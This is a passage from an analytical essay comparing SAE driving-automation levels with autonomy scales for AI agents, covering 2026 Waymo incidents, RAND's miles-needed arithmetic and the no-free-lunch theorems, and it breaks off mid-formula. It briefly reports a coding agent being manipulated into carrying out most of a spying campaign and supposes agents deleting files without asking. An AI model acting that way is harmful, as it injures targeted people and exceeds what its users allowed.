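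Dark traffic lights were a familiar event, and Waymo's cars had the right rule for them, but thousands of dark lights on one evening caused trouble. Koopman's arithmetic and the Good–Turing estimate don't account for such clusters, because both treat events as if they arrived one at a time. Stanford CIS, a research centre for internet law, pointed out that robotaxis also blocked other robotaxis, so one stop could cause another.

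The floods of spring 2026 exposed the opposite fault. On 20 April, an empty Waymo in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. The water swept it into a creek, according to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026). Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, states that the cars "may slow but not stop" for such water on faster roads.

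As a stopgap, Waymo used weather controls and map changes the same day to exclude more conditions from the system's approved scope of operation, which J3016 calls the operational design domain. That probably made the cars safer, but it also took them further from Level 5.

It didn't keep the cars out of the water either. A month later, a storm flooded streets in Atlanta before any flash flood advisory had gone out, according to Waymo. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) describes how a 20-minute commute took one of the newspaper's videographers two and a half hours because her Waymo got stuck three times. Under a bridge, her car took the right lane, although human drivers were getting through in the left lane, where the water was lower.

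Road works are an even more ordinary obstacle. On 5 November 2026, three Waymos drove into a closed construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). These incidents led to the freeway ban, which the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) imposed on 11 November and announced six days later. The department said Waymo had already taken corrective action over similar incidents in May, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

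All of these failures can be explained without a heavy tail. Tech Brew (2026) makes the same point about Waymo's trouble with school buses, which are too common to count as edge cases, the industry's term for rare or unusual situations. Koopman responds that a situation is an edge case for the car if the car's training data contain too few examples of it, however often people see it.

That definition makes the heavy-tail argument harder to refute, but it also changes what the argument is about. If common situations can be edge cases, a developer has to handle many rare situations and may also be slow to fix the problems it has already found. Koopman's arithmetic assumed that every fix works. He now doubts this, partly because a school district reportedly tried to help train Waymos to stop for its buses and failed. He suspects that when a single neural network learns the whole driving task,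 engineers have trouble working out which new data will correct a particular error.

### How many miles would prove it?

A developer might reply that a list of mishaps proves nothing, and that the cars should be judged on their record over many miles. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated in *Driving to Safety* how many miles that would take.

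They began with the case most favourable to the developer, in which nobody dies during the test. If F is the chance of a death in any one mile, the chance of getting through that mile without one is R = 1 − F. If every mile carries the same risk, the chance of driving n miles without a death is Rⁿ.

Now suppose that the cars are exactly as dangerous as human drivers. They might still have a long run without a death, by luck. To be 95 percent confident that the cars are no worse than people, the run has to be so long that cars this dangerous would manage it only 5 percent of the time:

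Rⁿ = 0.05, and so n = ln(0.05) / ln(R)

In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles that Americans drove, so F is 0.0000000109 and R is 0.9999999891. The logarithm of 0.05 is about −2.996, and the logarithm of R is about −0.0000000109. Dividing the first by the second gives 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to drive that far.

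The 275 million miles is a minimum, since the same method requires about 435 million if one person dies during the test. The test is also hard to pass. Cars exactly as safe as human drivers would have a one in twenty chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, and even cars with a tenth of the human death rate would fail about a quarter of the time.

Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far the cars would have to drive if deaths did occur, and repeated the calculation for injuries and crashes, which are much more common than deaths.

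| What the miles should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77 per 100 million miles) | Reported crashes (190 per 100 million miles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than this, if none occur in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles | 51 million miles |
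| The rate is 20% lower than this, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles | 65 million miles |

One criticism of these figures matters little here. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND's model and two others relied on the Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. But the figure of 275 million miles comes from the formula above, which doesn't use a bell curve, and the figures in billions assume roughly 100 deaths, enough for the curve to work reasonably well.

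The assumption that nothing changes is a bigger weakness. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a system-safety mailing list, a safety researcher defends the calculation as a check on overconfident claims, but notes that it treats all the evidence as relevant, which would be certain only if nothing varied. Waymo updates its software and adds cities, so its oldest miles come from a somewhat different driver. The researcher and some colleagues prefer to ask how much test driving adds to the confidence a developer already had from its engineering. This approach usually requires fewer miles, but someone has to justify the starting confidence.

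The formula also has no term for weather or place. It treats all miles alike, so its result holds only for the mix of conditions in the test. Suppose 1 percent of a 275-million-mile test took place in snow. Human drivers average about 0.03 deaths over those 2.75 million miles, so completing them without a death would be almost no evidence about the risk of fatal crashes in snow.

This is why Level 5 is so much harder to prove than Level 4. Kalra and Paddock set out to test full automation in the Level 5 sense, so they compared it with the death rate for all driving in the United States. They noted that a more limited system would need a different benchmark. The maker of a limited system can choose the claim as well as the benchmark. It could claim, for example, that its cars are as safe as human drivers on a particular 50 square miles of city streets, except in floods. That claim covers a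 definite set of miles, so testers can sample from them and look up the safety record of human drivers on the same streets. If they find a condition that the cars can't handle, the maker can exclude it and make a smaller claim.

The maker of a Level 5 car can't exclude any situation that a typical driver would manage, and nobody has a list of all those situations. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that industry safety standards are poorly suited to this problem because they concentrate on hazards already identified and assume that a person is supervising. Test tracks are safer than public roads and simulators are cheaper, and Kalra and Paddock suggest simulation as one way to supplement road testing. But tracks and simulators also test only what somebody has thought of, as Koopman put it in his NASA talk.

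Boundaries help less than this suggests if conditions can change inside them. The power failure and the flooding both happened within Waymo's service areas. A rule against driving in floods works only if the car or its operator recognizes a flood in time, and in Atlanta neither did.

### What Waymo's safety record covers

Waymo claims that over the miles its cars have driven with no specialist on board, they have had 95 percent fewer serious crashes and 82 percent fewer crashes that cause injuries than human drivers (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The Los Angeles Times analyzed federal data and found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling (*California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, 2026). The newspaper also reports that the number of Waymo accidents in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company put more cars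 on the road.

By RAND's method, a few million miles should be enough to detect the claimed 82 percent reduction in injuries, because injuries are common and the reduction is so large. In December 2025 Waymo put its total at more than 100 million miles. That is still too few to show whether its cars cause fewer deaths than average human drivers, who would have about one death in 100 million miles.

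The record also covers only the places and days Waymo chose to operate. When the company suspends service for a storm, its record gains no miles or crashes, while human drivers continue to have accidents in the rain. A fair comparison has to use human figures from the same streets and weather, and even then it can't show how Waymo would perform in the weather when it suspends service.

A good safety record is therefore valuable evidence that Waymo's Level 4 system works as intended, but much weaker evidence about Level 5. Crash statistics also leave out a car that stands still in a junction for ten minutes without being hit.

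### What the last roads cost

When a company starts with the busiest streets, each road it adds tends to carry fewer trips than the one before, but the work of making a road safe to drive doesn't fall at the same rate. A taxi fleet might drive 10,000 miles a year on a mountain road. According to RAND's table, it would have to drive 3.9 million miles there without an injury to show that its cars injure people no more often than human drivers do, which would take 390 years.

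Rather than test a mountain road like that, the company would argue that it resembles other roads where its cars already do well, and count those miles too. So the cost of adding the last roads depends mostly on how well evidence from one place applies to another. If it applies well, a quiet road costs little more than a survey and a map. If each district has its own surprises, the company has to pay to discover them, and the fares from a few hundred trips won't cover that cost.

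A new climate can also require new equipment. The Los Angeles Times reports that Waymo designed its new Ojai taxis to perform better in adverse conditions. A company has to buy snow equipment even for a city that gets only three weeks of snow a year.

Staff are the other expense. Koopman thinks robotaxis can't operate widely without remote assistants, and that the business works only if a company needs few enough of them. Cars will probably need help more often per mile in unfamiliar areas, and thinly populated areas will bring in fewer fares to pay for the assistants. The December power cut also showed that a company staffed for a normal evening won't have enough assistants for a bad one.

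The last improvements in reliability may also be expensive. Russell Ong of iMerit, a firm that labels edge-case data for developers, told Tech Brew that executives would be comfortable if the required reliability were 99.9 percent, but that carmakers have learned it is closer to 99.997. Closing that gap means eliminating about 97 of every 100 remaining failures.

Once a company has taught its software to handle a flooded underpass, every car in the fleet can handle one, so expanding to the next city with underpasses costs less. These savings could more than offset the fall in demand for a long time, though they are least likely to do so for a condition that exists in only one place.

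### Should cars have to pass a test that people don't?

People can get a driving licence after perhaps half an hour on the road with an examiner, usually in fair weather, and can then legally drive through blizzards. By comparison, it may seem unfair to require 275 million miles of testing from a machine.

The short test works because we already know a lot about human drivers. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, which provides ample evidence of how often licensed drivers crash. Learners also bring years of experience of the world to the test. Koopman says that drivers who meet something entirely new usually sense that something is wrong, slow down and manage somehow. The examiner doesn't have to check for this. A new driving system has no such record, so passing the same half-hour test would be much weaker evidence that it could cope with a blizzard.

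People's mistakes are also more varied than a fleet's. If one driver misreads a junction, the next probably won't. Cars in a fleet share software, so a flaw in one is present in all of them, and they may all encounter it on the same night.

But exhaustive proof is too much to ask, because SAE measures Level 5 against typically skilled drivers, who are sometimes baffled too. On 12 January 2026 in Austin, a robotaxi drove past a stopped school bus that had its red lights on and its stop signs out, after three human drivers had done the same. *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance* (Koopman, 2026) uses the case to show that remote assistants can cause incidents too. A Level 5 car would be allowed some such errors, provided it made them no more often than human drivers do.

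A stronger reply to Koopman is that modern driving systems learn general skills, so they don't need to have encountered every situation. The Good–Turing estimate gives the chance that the next odd event will be new, not the chance that the car will fail to handle it. A car that had never encountered a sofa in the road might still drive around it. Waymo's expansion to 15 metropolitan areas is some evidence for this, since it would have been very slow if the cars had needed to learn each city from scratch.

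It is hard to say how much that would help. Koopman's 2018 examples counted only unsafe surprises, meaning those the system had failed to generalise to. Better generalisation would make these rarer, but the ones that remained would still have a heavy tail. Mobileye's *Why learning from data gets harder in the tail* argues that heavy-tailed scenarios also slow down learning, although Mobileye sells driving systems and has a stake in how people build them. The Atlanta floods are a small piece of evidence against easy generalisation. Waymo had known about the problem for a month, but its cars still drove into water on different streets.

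### How often may a Level 5 car stop?

The last reply is that a car can pull over when it meets a situation it can't interpret, which SAE allows at Level 5 as well as Level 4. A car that always detected when it needed to stop could be safe however many surprises it met. That would largely answer the safety part of the heavy-tail argument.

A car that stopped at every unfamiliar sight could be safe on every road in the country and still be useless on most of them. SAE allows a Level 5 system to stop only where a typically skilled driver would also have to give up. The gap between a system and Level 5 is therefore how often it stops, or refuses to start, when such a driver would have carried on.

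One could in principle measure this by taking a random sample of 1,000 car trips made in a region last year and counting how many the system would have failed to complete. In an invented example, 900 trips lie outside its service area, it declines another 20 because of the weather, and it accepts the other 80 but strands one passenger. Its operator could truthfully report a failure rate of one trip in 80. For Level 5, the relevant failure rate is 921 in 1,000, minus any trips the system declined for purely legal or commercial reasons, which SAE's exception allows. A typical driver would have failed on very few of the same 1,000 trips.

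Such a measure would record progress within Level 4, which SAE's scale doesn't. It would also show whether a claim to Level 5 was believable, though it wouldn't determine a system's official level.

A low stopping rate is good only if the car still stops when it should. The Waymo in San Antonio would have lowered its stopping rate by reaching the other side, even though it should have stopped. Anyone who publishes a stopping rate should therefore also publish the crash rate and the number of times the car kept driving into a hazard it should have avoided.

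Averages can also hide the worst days. Sixteen hundred stops spread over a year would cause little disruption in San Francisco, but when they all happened in one evening, they held up an ambulance. Baidu has had the same problem as Waymo. In April 2026 at least a hundred of its robotaxis stopped abruptly in traffic in a Chinese city, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026).

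During the power cut, the cars made nearly 1,600 long stops and crossed some 7,000 dark signals, or about 23 stops for every 100 signals crossed. Some of those cars were probably stuck in the same gridlock as other traffic, so this crude rate overstates how often the software was at fault.

Even less is publicly known about ordinary days. California publishes how often safety drivers took control of cars operating under testing permits. Those cars drove more than 9 million miles in the year to November 2025, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026). The reports exclude Waymo's commercial rides. In March, San Francisco's supervisors asked Waymo how long its stalled cars had blocked traffic and how many remote operators it had relative to the size of its fleet. Its representatives declined to answer, SFCTA reports.

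## What do scales for AI agents put at the top, and has any agent reached it?

J3016 reserves Level 5 for cars that can drive almost anywhere, while most scales for AI agents reserve their top level for agents that work without people. A Level 5 car can ask a remote assistant about a bag in the road and still be Level 5, but on some agent scales, an agent that asked its user for similar help would drop a level.

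AI agents have no equivalent of J3016. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) points out that the field lacks a standard way to classify how autonomous an agent is. Several groups have written their own scales, and the same agent can be at the top of one and in the middle of another.

### From a veto to silence

Numbered scales of automation are older than J3016. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) traces them to Sheridan and Verplank, who drew up ten levels of automation for remotely operated undersea machines in 1978. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens restated the scale for automation in general in 2000. *An Ontological AI-and-Law Framework for the Autonomous Levels of AI Legal Reasoning* (Eliot, 2020) lists the 2000 version.

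Suppose the computer on an unmanned submersible works out that it should surface. At Level 5 it surfaces if the operator approves. At Level 6 it surfaces unless the operator vetoes this within a limited time. At Level 7 it surfaces and then tells the operator. At Level 8 it surfaces and tells the operator only if asked, and at Level 9 only if it decides to. At Level 10 the computer "decides everything, acts autonomously, ignoring the human".

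The submersible surfaces without permission at both Level 7 and Level 10. The steps between them mostly reduce what the operator finds out, without giving the computer more work.

The scale also leaves out scope. A controller that shuts down an overheating pump without consulting anyone could reasonably be rated Level 10, although it makes only one kind of decision.

### The user who can only watch

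*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) takes a similar approach. It defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without its user, and names its five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer.

The paper follows one request through all five levels. A user asks how generative AI has affected the American economy since the release of ChatGPT in 2022, and has an agent that can browse the web, run code and write documents. At Level 1 the user plans the work and does the reading, while the agent suggests searches and summarises reports. At Level 2 they divide the tasks between them, and the user can take over the agent's share at any point. At Level 3 the agent does most of the work but asks the user which literature to explore. At Level 4 it interrupts only when it is stuck or needs approval,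 for example when an analysis tool requires a key. At Level 5 the user sends the request and gets back a finished report with code and charts. While the agent works, the user can read its activity log or press an emergency off-switch, but can't give it further instructions.

The model, the tools and the request are the same at all five levels. A developer can move the agent down from Level 5 by adding a button that lets the user approve a step, and back up by removing it. Feng and colleagues intend this, because they treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability. One of their examples is an agent that can only use a calculator but may still have high autonomy because it runs in the background all day without supervision.

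Their Level 5 therefore specifies the user's role but not the scope of the agent's work, so a narrow agent can meet it today. A program that used a language model to sort a shop's invoices every night, with no controls except an off-switch, would be a Level 5 agent even if it filed a third of the invoices under the wrong supplier. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), which grades research systems from 0 to 5 by how much people intervene, contains the same warning that a Level 5 system "may produce trivial or incorrect work".

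The invoice sorter is closest to SAE's Level 4, since it does a whole job within limits its maker chose. Eliot says the operational design domain lets SAE avoid an all-or-nothing choice, because a system can be fully in charge of part of a domain. Feng's scale has no separate level for bounded agents, so one that needs no help is rated at the top.

The user in Feng's scale can also be another AI, so an agent that asks a second AI to approve its purchases is at Level 4 even if no person is involved. A Level 5 agent, by contrast, may have a person reading its log all day. Someone worried about people losing track of what agents do might reasonably be more concerned about this Level 4 agent.

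Liu and colleagues assign every agent at Feng's Level 5 to their highest risk tier, whatever its other scores. The invoice sorter would therefore be in the same tier as an agent with authority to move a company's money. Feng and colleagues think the risks of Level 5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases, but they make an exception for closed environments where an agent's actions can't affect the outside world.

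### Better than 99 percent of skilled adults

A group at Google DeepMind proposed a very different top level in *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023). The paper has one scale for how capable an AI system is and another for how autonomously people use it. It describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI at least as capable as a human at most tasks.

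"Levels of AGI" sets out an autonomy scale that runs from no AI, through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert, to Level 5, "AI as an Agent", which is fully autonomous. It also predicts what kind of AI would "unlock" each level, meaning that people could successfully deploy and adopt AI at that level. It expects Level 5 to require either Exceptional AGI, which performs at least as well as the 99th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks, or superintelligence, which outperforms everyone.

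Morris and colleagues list only general systems as likely to unlock full autonomy, the top of their scale, but this is a forecast. The level's short definition doesn't prevent a less capable agent from reaching it first. The forecast also fits driving badly, because a Level 5 car does only one kind of work and they would classify it as narrow AI. They were probably thinking of a different product, since their example of a Level 5 agent is an autonomous personal assistant, whose owner might ask for almost anything.

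They also write that a fully autonomous AI acts in an aligned way without continuous oversight "but knows when to consult humans". A Level 5 agent on Feng's scale has no way to consult its user, so an agent can meet both definitions only by consulting other people.

### What "all tasks" includes

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted their autonomy scale from SAE's J3016. At their top level, A.5, a system "is able to perform all tasks without oversight or control". This is stricter than Level 5 in J3016, which allows a car to wait out a blizzard and gives its passengers some control, such as choosing the destination.

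They also changed the level below, A.4, at which an agent performs all tasks in certain circumstances and its principal, the person or organisation it acts for, maintains oversight when those circumstances don't hold. A.4 is closer to SAE's Level 3 than to its Level 4, because it relies on a person when the system can't continue.

"All tasks" could mean every task in a system's domain or any task that anyone might set. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put a Waymo at A.4 although it can only drive, so in that case the phrase must mean all driving tasks. On that reading, a narrow system could also reach A.5. If the phrase means any task that anyone might set, A.5 is much more demanding, and it isn't obvious that anyone can define it.

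Kasirzadeh and Gabriel reduce the confusion by rating generality on a separate scale from autonomy. The generality scale runs from G.1, mastery of a single task, such as a game, to G.5, every human cognitive task. They rate the Waymo A.4 for autonomy but only G.2 for generality. They rate Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model, A.3 and G.3 with its tools switched on. The taxi needs less help and the language model can do more kinds of work, so a single scale would have to rank one above the other for no good reason.

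They also have a scale for goals. Up to GC.4, it measures how complicated a goal the agent can pursue, for instance how many subgoals it has to balance. At GC.5, the agent can also generate its own goals "in an unbounded way". This last step, too, differs in kind from the earlier ones, because GC.3 and GC.4 agents may both get their goals from people.

In Mirsky's *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025), an L4 agent has full autonomy under constraints and a human can override it, while an L5 agent has full autonomy in all conditions. Because the step from L4 to L5 changes both the conditions and the override, an agent that could work in all conditions but still obeyed a human override would not clearly belong to either level.

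A scale for a single profession can avoid much of this by naming the job, because nobody has to decide which unrelated tasks the machine should be able to do. Eliot quotes one for medical robots, by Yang and colleagues, whose Level 5 is a "robotic surgeon" that can perform an entire operation.

### Code without constraints

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues at Hugging Face grade agents by how much of a program the AI model controls. At the lowest level, the program only prints what the model writes. At the second, the model chooses between two branches of the program. At the third, it chooses which tool to run and with what inputs, and at the fourth, it decides which step to take next and when to stop. At the fifth and highest level, the model writes and runs new code.

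This definition comes from their table. In the text, they add that a fully autonomous agent can write and run its own code "beyond predefined constraints". An agent that writes a program and runs it in a sealed environment, with no internet connection and no access to other files, therefore meets the definition in the table but not the one in the text.

Neither version requires the agent to choose its own goals. The table illustrates the top level with a line of code that takes the user's request as input. Mitchell and colleagues still list the system as being in control, and object to such agents because they think unrestricted code could override people.

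### The top levels side by side

The table below compares these definitions with formal Level 5 in driving. "Not stated" means the level's definition leaves the matter open.

| Top level | Scope | Independence | Goal-setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 10 of the ten-level scale, as restated in 2000 | Not stated | Ignores the human | Not stated |
| Morris and colleagues, Level 5 | Not stated, but they expect it to need very capable general AI | No continuous oversight, but consults people when it should | Not stated, though it must act in an aligned way |
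| Mitchell and colleagues, top level | Whatever the agent's code can do; the text removes predefined constraints | The system is in control | Starts from a user's request in their example |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, A.5 | "All tasks", with a separate scale for generality | No oversight or control | A separate scale, which ends with agents that generate their own goals |
| Feng and colleagues, Level 5 | Any, however narrow | No user involvement except an off-switch | The user makes the initial request |
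| SAE Level 5, for comparison | Every road and condition in a region that a typical driver could manage | Does all the driving, but may get remote advice | The user or dispatcher chooses the destination |

SAE defines the scope of Level 5 explicitly and allows remote advice. Feng and colleagues leave scope unspecified but are stricter about such advice. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel demand the most, because their top level, A.5, requires an agent to perform "all tasks" without oversight or control.

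These top levels require less of an agent in goal-setting than in any other respect. An agent can reach most of them while working entirely on someone else's request, although calling it "fully autonomous" may seem to mean that it has its own aims.

### Has any agent reached the top?

Agents have been at Level 5, the top of Feng's scale, since at least June 2025. Feng and colleagues placed two systems there based on public releases and demonstrations. Voyager plays the video game Minecraft, and The AI Scientist carries out machine-learning research and writes it up as a paper. Both are narrower in scope than the personal assistant that Morris and colleagues had in mind.

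*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, September 2026) states that fully autonomous agents are "not yet in operation". The next page reproduces Feng's scale without its examples, so a reader wouldn't know that Feng and colleagues had already placed two systems at the top. The statement relies on a 2025 source, so it is weak evidence about agents built since then. It may still be true if "fully autonomous" means able to do any job without people, as some other scales suggest.

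Whether SWE-agent has reached the top level depends on the scale. It is a coding agent that navigates a software project, edits files and runs tests. It qualifies for the top level in Mitchell's table because it writes and executes code. Feng and colleagues put it at Level 4 because they think it still needs a user to approve some actions or step in when it fails.

Deep research agents, which search the web and write long reports, also get mixed ratings. Liu and colleagues give them as their example of "autonomous agents" that need minimal human intervention, while Feng and colleagues put Google's version, Gemini Deep Research, at Level 3. The two groups may still agree about what these products do. Liu and colleagues are naming a type of product, and many products of that type ask the user to review a plan before they start.

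More recent ratings also stop short of the top level. *ASTELD* (2026), a framework for classifying agents, rates the agent OpenClaw at up to Level 4 on a five-level scale from the think tank Interface. OpenClaw can break down a complex goal and carry it out from start to finish, but Level 5 requires fully autonomous operation with no human oversight. The two levels seem to differ mainly in whether anyone is supervising, so an agent might move closer to Level 5 if its owner stopped paying attention.

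*Agents of Chaos* (2026) gives a much lower rating to agents that send email, run commands on a computer and manage files. It places them at L2 on Mirsky's scale because they can't reliably tell when a task is beyond them. To reach L3, an agent must notice this and hand the task to a person before things go wrong.

On Mirsky's scale, an agent has to learn to ask for help before it can move up from L2, but on Feng's scale, asking the user for help keeps an agent below Level 5. If an agent fails to notice trouble, as the Waymo that drove into floodwater in San Antonio did, it won't ask for help and could look highly autonomous to anyone who only counts its questions.

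*The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) describes three levels for medical agents. At the highest, an agent handles a whole clinical workflow with minimal human oversight, from checking the quality of a scan through diagnosis to scheduling the follow-up. The agent can pass exceptional cases to a person, so in this respect the level resembles Level 4 on Feng's scale. No current system fully achieves this level, according to the July 2026 survey. It is hard to reach because of the amount of work the agent has to do well, even though the agent may ask for help.

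Companies that use agents face the same uncertainty. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), a framework for a large enterprise, distinguishes agents that resemble senior operators from those that resemble managers or decision-makers. It puts some of the most advanced coding tools in the first group and calls it "debatable" how many applications belong in the second.

Morris and colleagues marked their Level 5 as "not yet unlocked", but their assessment of AI systems dates from September 2023. Coding agents have changed too much since then for it to show whether any agent has reached their Level 5 now. Answering that would require assessing current systems against the 99th-percentile forecast and checking whether they consult people when they should.

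### Testing how much help an agent needs

A developer can call an agent fully autonomous simply by leaving out the approval button. To check such claims, Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation", which measures the least help an agent needs to do its work well enough.

The evaluator first chooses a set of tasks and a pass mark. In the first round the agent works alone, and if it reaches the pass mark it is at Level 5. If it fails, a standby user gives the kind of help typical of Level 4, such as approving or rejecting actions. If that isn't enough, the next round adds the advice typical of Level 3, and so on. The user records each intervention, and the evaluator uses the record to assign a level. Testing an agent down to Level 1 takes five rounds, so Feng and colleagues suggest starting at the level the evaluator expects.

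In an invented example, an agent completes 62 percent of the tasks alone, 78 percent when a user approves its actions, and 91 percent when a user also gives it advice. The same results can put it at three different levels:

| Pass mark | First round that passes | Level |
|---|---|---|
| 60 percent | Working alone | 5 |
| 75 percent | With approvals | 4 |
| 90 percent | With advice | 3 |

The level depends just as much on the choice of tasks. The invoice sorter might reach Level 5 on invoices and fail every round on any other task. A level from an assisted evaluation therefore means little unless the evaluator also publishes the tasks and the pass mark.

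The test also differs slightly from the definition. Feng's Level 5 agent has no means of involving its user, but any agent that succeeds without help is rated Level 5 under the test. An agent with an approval button could pass the first round if it never needed the button. The rating therefore depends partly on capability, although Feng and colleagues set out to measure autonomy separately.

The scoring could also reward recklessness. If an agent deletes a folder without asking and the user happens to no longer want it, a test that scores only the final result would count this as a success, although a sensible assistant would have checked first. Including some tasks where the agent should ask would help, but an agent that asks isn't completing those tasks without a user.

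*Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025) proposes instead to inspect the code that controls an agent without running the agent, and tests this method on applications built with AutoGen, a framework for making agents. Inspection is cheaper and safer than a live test, and it suits the wording of Feng's Level 5 because an inspector can look for an approval step in the code. Feng and colleagues object that it doesn't capture how users and agents interact. Finding an approval step, for example, doesn't show how often the agent triggers it.

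Once people are using an agent, its operator can simply count how often they step in. Lassiter and Bent include two such measures in their survey:

intervention rate = tasks in which a person stepped in / all tasks

interventions per step = number of interventions / number of steps

The rate at which an agent needs help per step and the rate per task can give very different impressions of the same agent. Suppose that each step has a 0.5 percent chance of needing a person, independently of the others. The chance of finishing a task of n steps without help is then 0.995ⁿ, by the same reasoning that Kalra and Paddock used for miles without a death. A person would have to help with about 5 percent of 10-step tasks and about 63 percent of 200-step tasks.

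A company that gives its agent longer tasks could therefore see its intervention rate rise even as the agent improves. It could also lower the rate by splitting long tasks into short ones. Anyone comparing two agents needs to know how long their tasks were and whether supervisors watched closely enough to step in when they should have.

Another way to describe an agent's independence is to report how much of the work it did. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had manipulated its coding agent, Claude Code, into spying on roughly 30 targets. Claude Code carried out around 80 to 90 percent of the attack autonomously, according to Liu and colleagues. Even a percentage that high doesn't establish full autonomy, because it doesn't show which decisions people kept for themselves. If the remaining 10 to 20 percent included choosing the targets, the agent had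 very little say over the attack's purpose, even though it worked with a great deal of independence.

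## Can "any task" be defined well enough to serve as a level?

A Level 5 car has to handle the public roads of one region, in whatever conditions a typically skilled person could drive there. An agent meant for any task has no such limits. Nobody has listed all tasks the way somebody could list a country's roads, and no typical person can do surgery, tax law and bridge design. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put a system that performs "all tasks" at the top of their scale, but that level is useful only if people can tell which tasks the phrase includes.

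The harshest complaint is that unlimited scope is incoherent, so no system could have it, however capable. Its best support is a group of mathematical results called the no-free-lunch theorems.

### Two unread emails

Suppose a program sorts emails into urgent ("yes") and not urgent ("no"). It has learned from 1,000 emails labelled by a person, and two more are still unlabelled. The person could label those two in four ways. The table shows how many answers are correct for three ways of guessing.

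| The person's labels | Guess yes, yes | Guess yes, no | Guess no, no |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes, yes | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| yes, no | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| no, yes | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| no, no | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the four labellings are equally likely, every guess gets one of the two emails right on average, the same as tossing a coin. The 1,000 labelled emails don't help, because all four labellings are compatible with them, and treating the four as equally likely assumes that past emails are no guide to the next two. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) concludes that in such a scenario "learning is impossible".

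Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved that, loosely speaking, for any two learning methods A and B, A does better on unseen cases in as many possible problems as B does. This holds even for methods nobody would use. Cross-validation, a standard technique, tests several candidate methods on examples held back from training and picks the best. Averaged over all possible problems, it does only as well as anti-cross-validation, which picks the worst.

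A year later, *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) proved a similar result for programs that search for the best solution to a problem. Averaged over all possible landscapes, a program that looks for the highest point by climbing does no better than one that walks downhill. In most possible landscapes, the height of one spot is unrelated to the height of the next, so the slope doesn't indicate where the highest point is.

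If an agent's level depended on its average over all possible tasks, then, every agent would be level with a coin.

Requiring success at every task instead of a good average doesn't help. The program reads the same emails whether the right answers are "yes, yes" or "no, no", so it can't get both tasks right. It could ask the person, but an agent that has to ask isn't at the top level of Feng's scale. So "performs all tasks" is a contradiction if taken literally, and a more powerful computer wouldn't change that.

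### What kind of world is it?

The obvious reply is that the world isn't an average over all possible problems. Wolpert and Macready agree, and say that the problems people face in practice certainly don't come from a flat distribution. They express an algorithm's performance in a way that allows for this:

average score = Σ P(f) × (score on problem f)

Here f is a possible problem, P(f) is the probability that it comes up, and Σ means the sum over all possible problems. An algorithm does well if it scores highly on the likely problems.

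Suppose both unread emails report a broken server, and people have nearly always marked such emails as urgent. "Yes, yes" might then have a probability of 70 percent and each of the other three labellings 10 percent. Guessing "yes" twice now gets 80 percent of the answers right on average, compared with 50 percent for guessing "yes, no" and 20 percent for guessing "no" twice.

This is how people and machines manage to learn anything, but Wolpert and Macready warn that knowing the distribution isn't flat doesn't tell anyone which algorithm to use. If "no, no" had the 70 percent, the best guess in the example would become the worst. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, adds that the algorithms tie again when averaged over all possible distributions. His example is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a list of cities.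 Researchers have spent thousands of person-years on it, and presumably their algorithms now suit the kinds of route that interest them, but that doesn't guarantee the algorithms will do well on other kinds of problem.

The warning matters less to someone building an agent than to someone defining a level. An agent that has learned from the actual world can pick up the world's regularities without anyone writing down P(f). Scientists similarly rely on cross-validation, although Wolpert says that nobody has formalised the assumption that would justify it. He adds that it is still hard to imagine a scientist who would prefer the opposite. But a level is a claim to other people about what a system can do, and they need to know which tasks the claim covers. The no-free-lunch theorems therefore refute the literal reading of "any task", but they don't count against very capable general agents.

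### Counting every task, but not equally

Perhaps a definition could include every task and still give more weight to some than to others. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed a measure that does this:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

The symbols have the following meanings:

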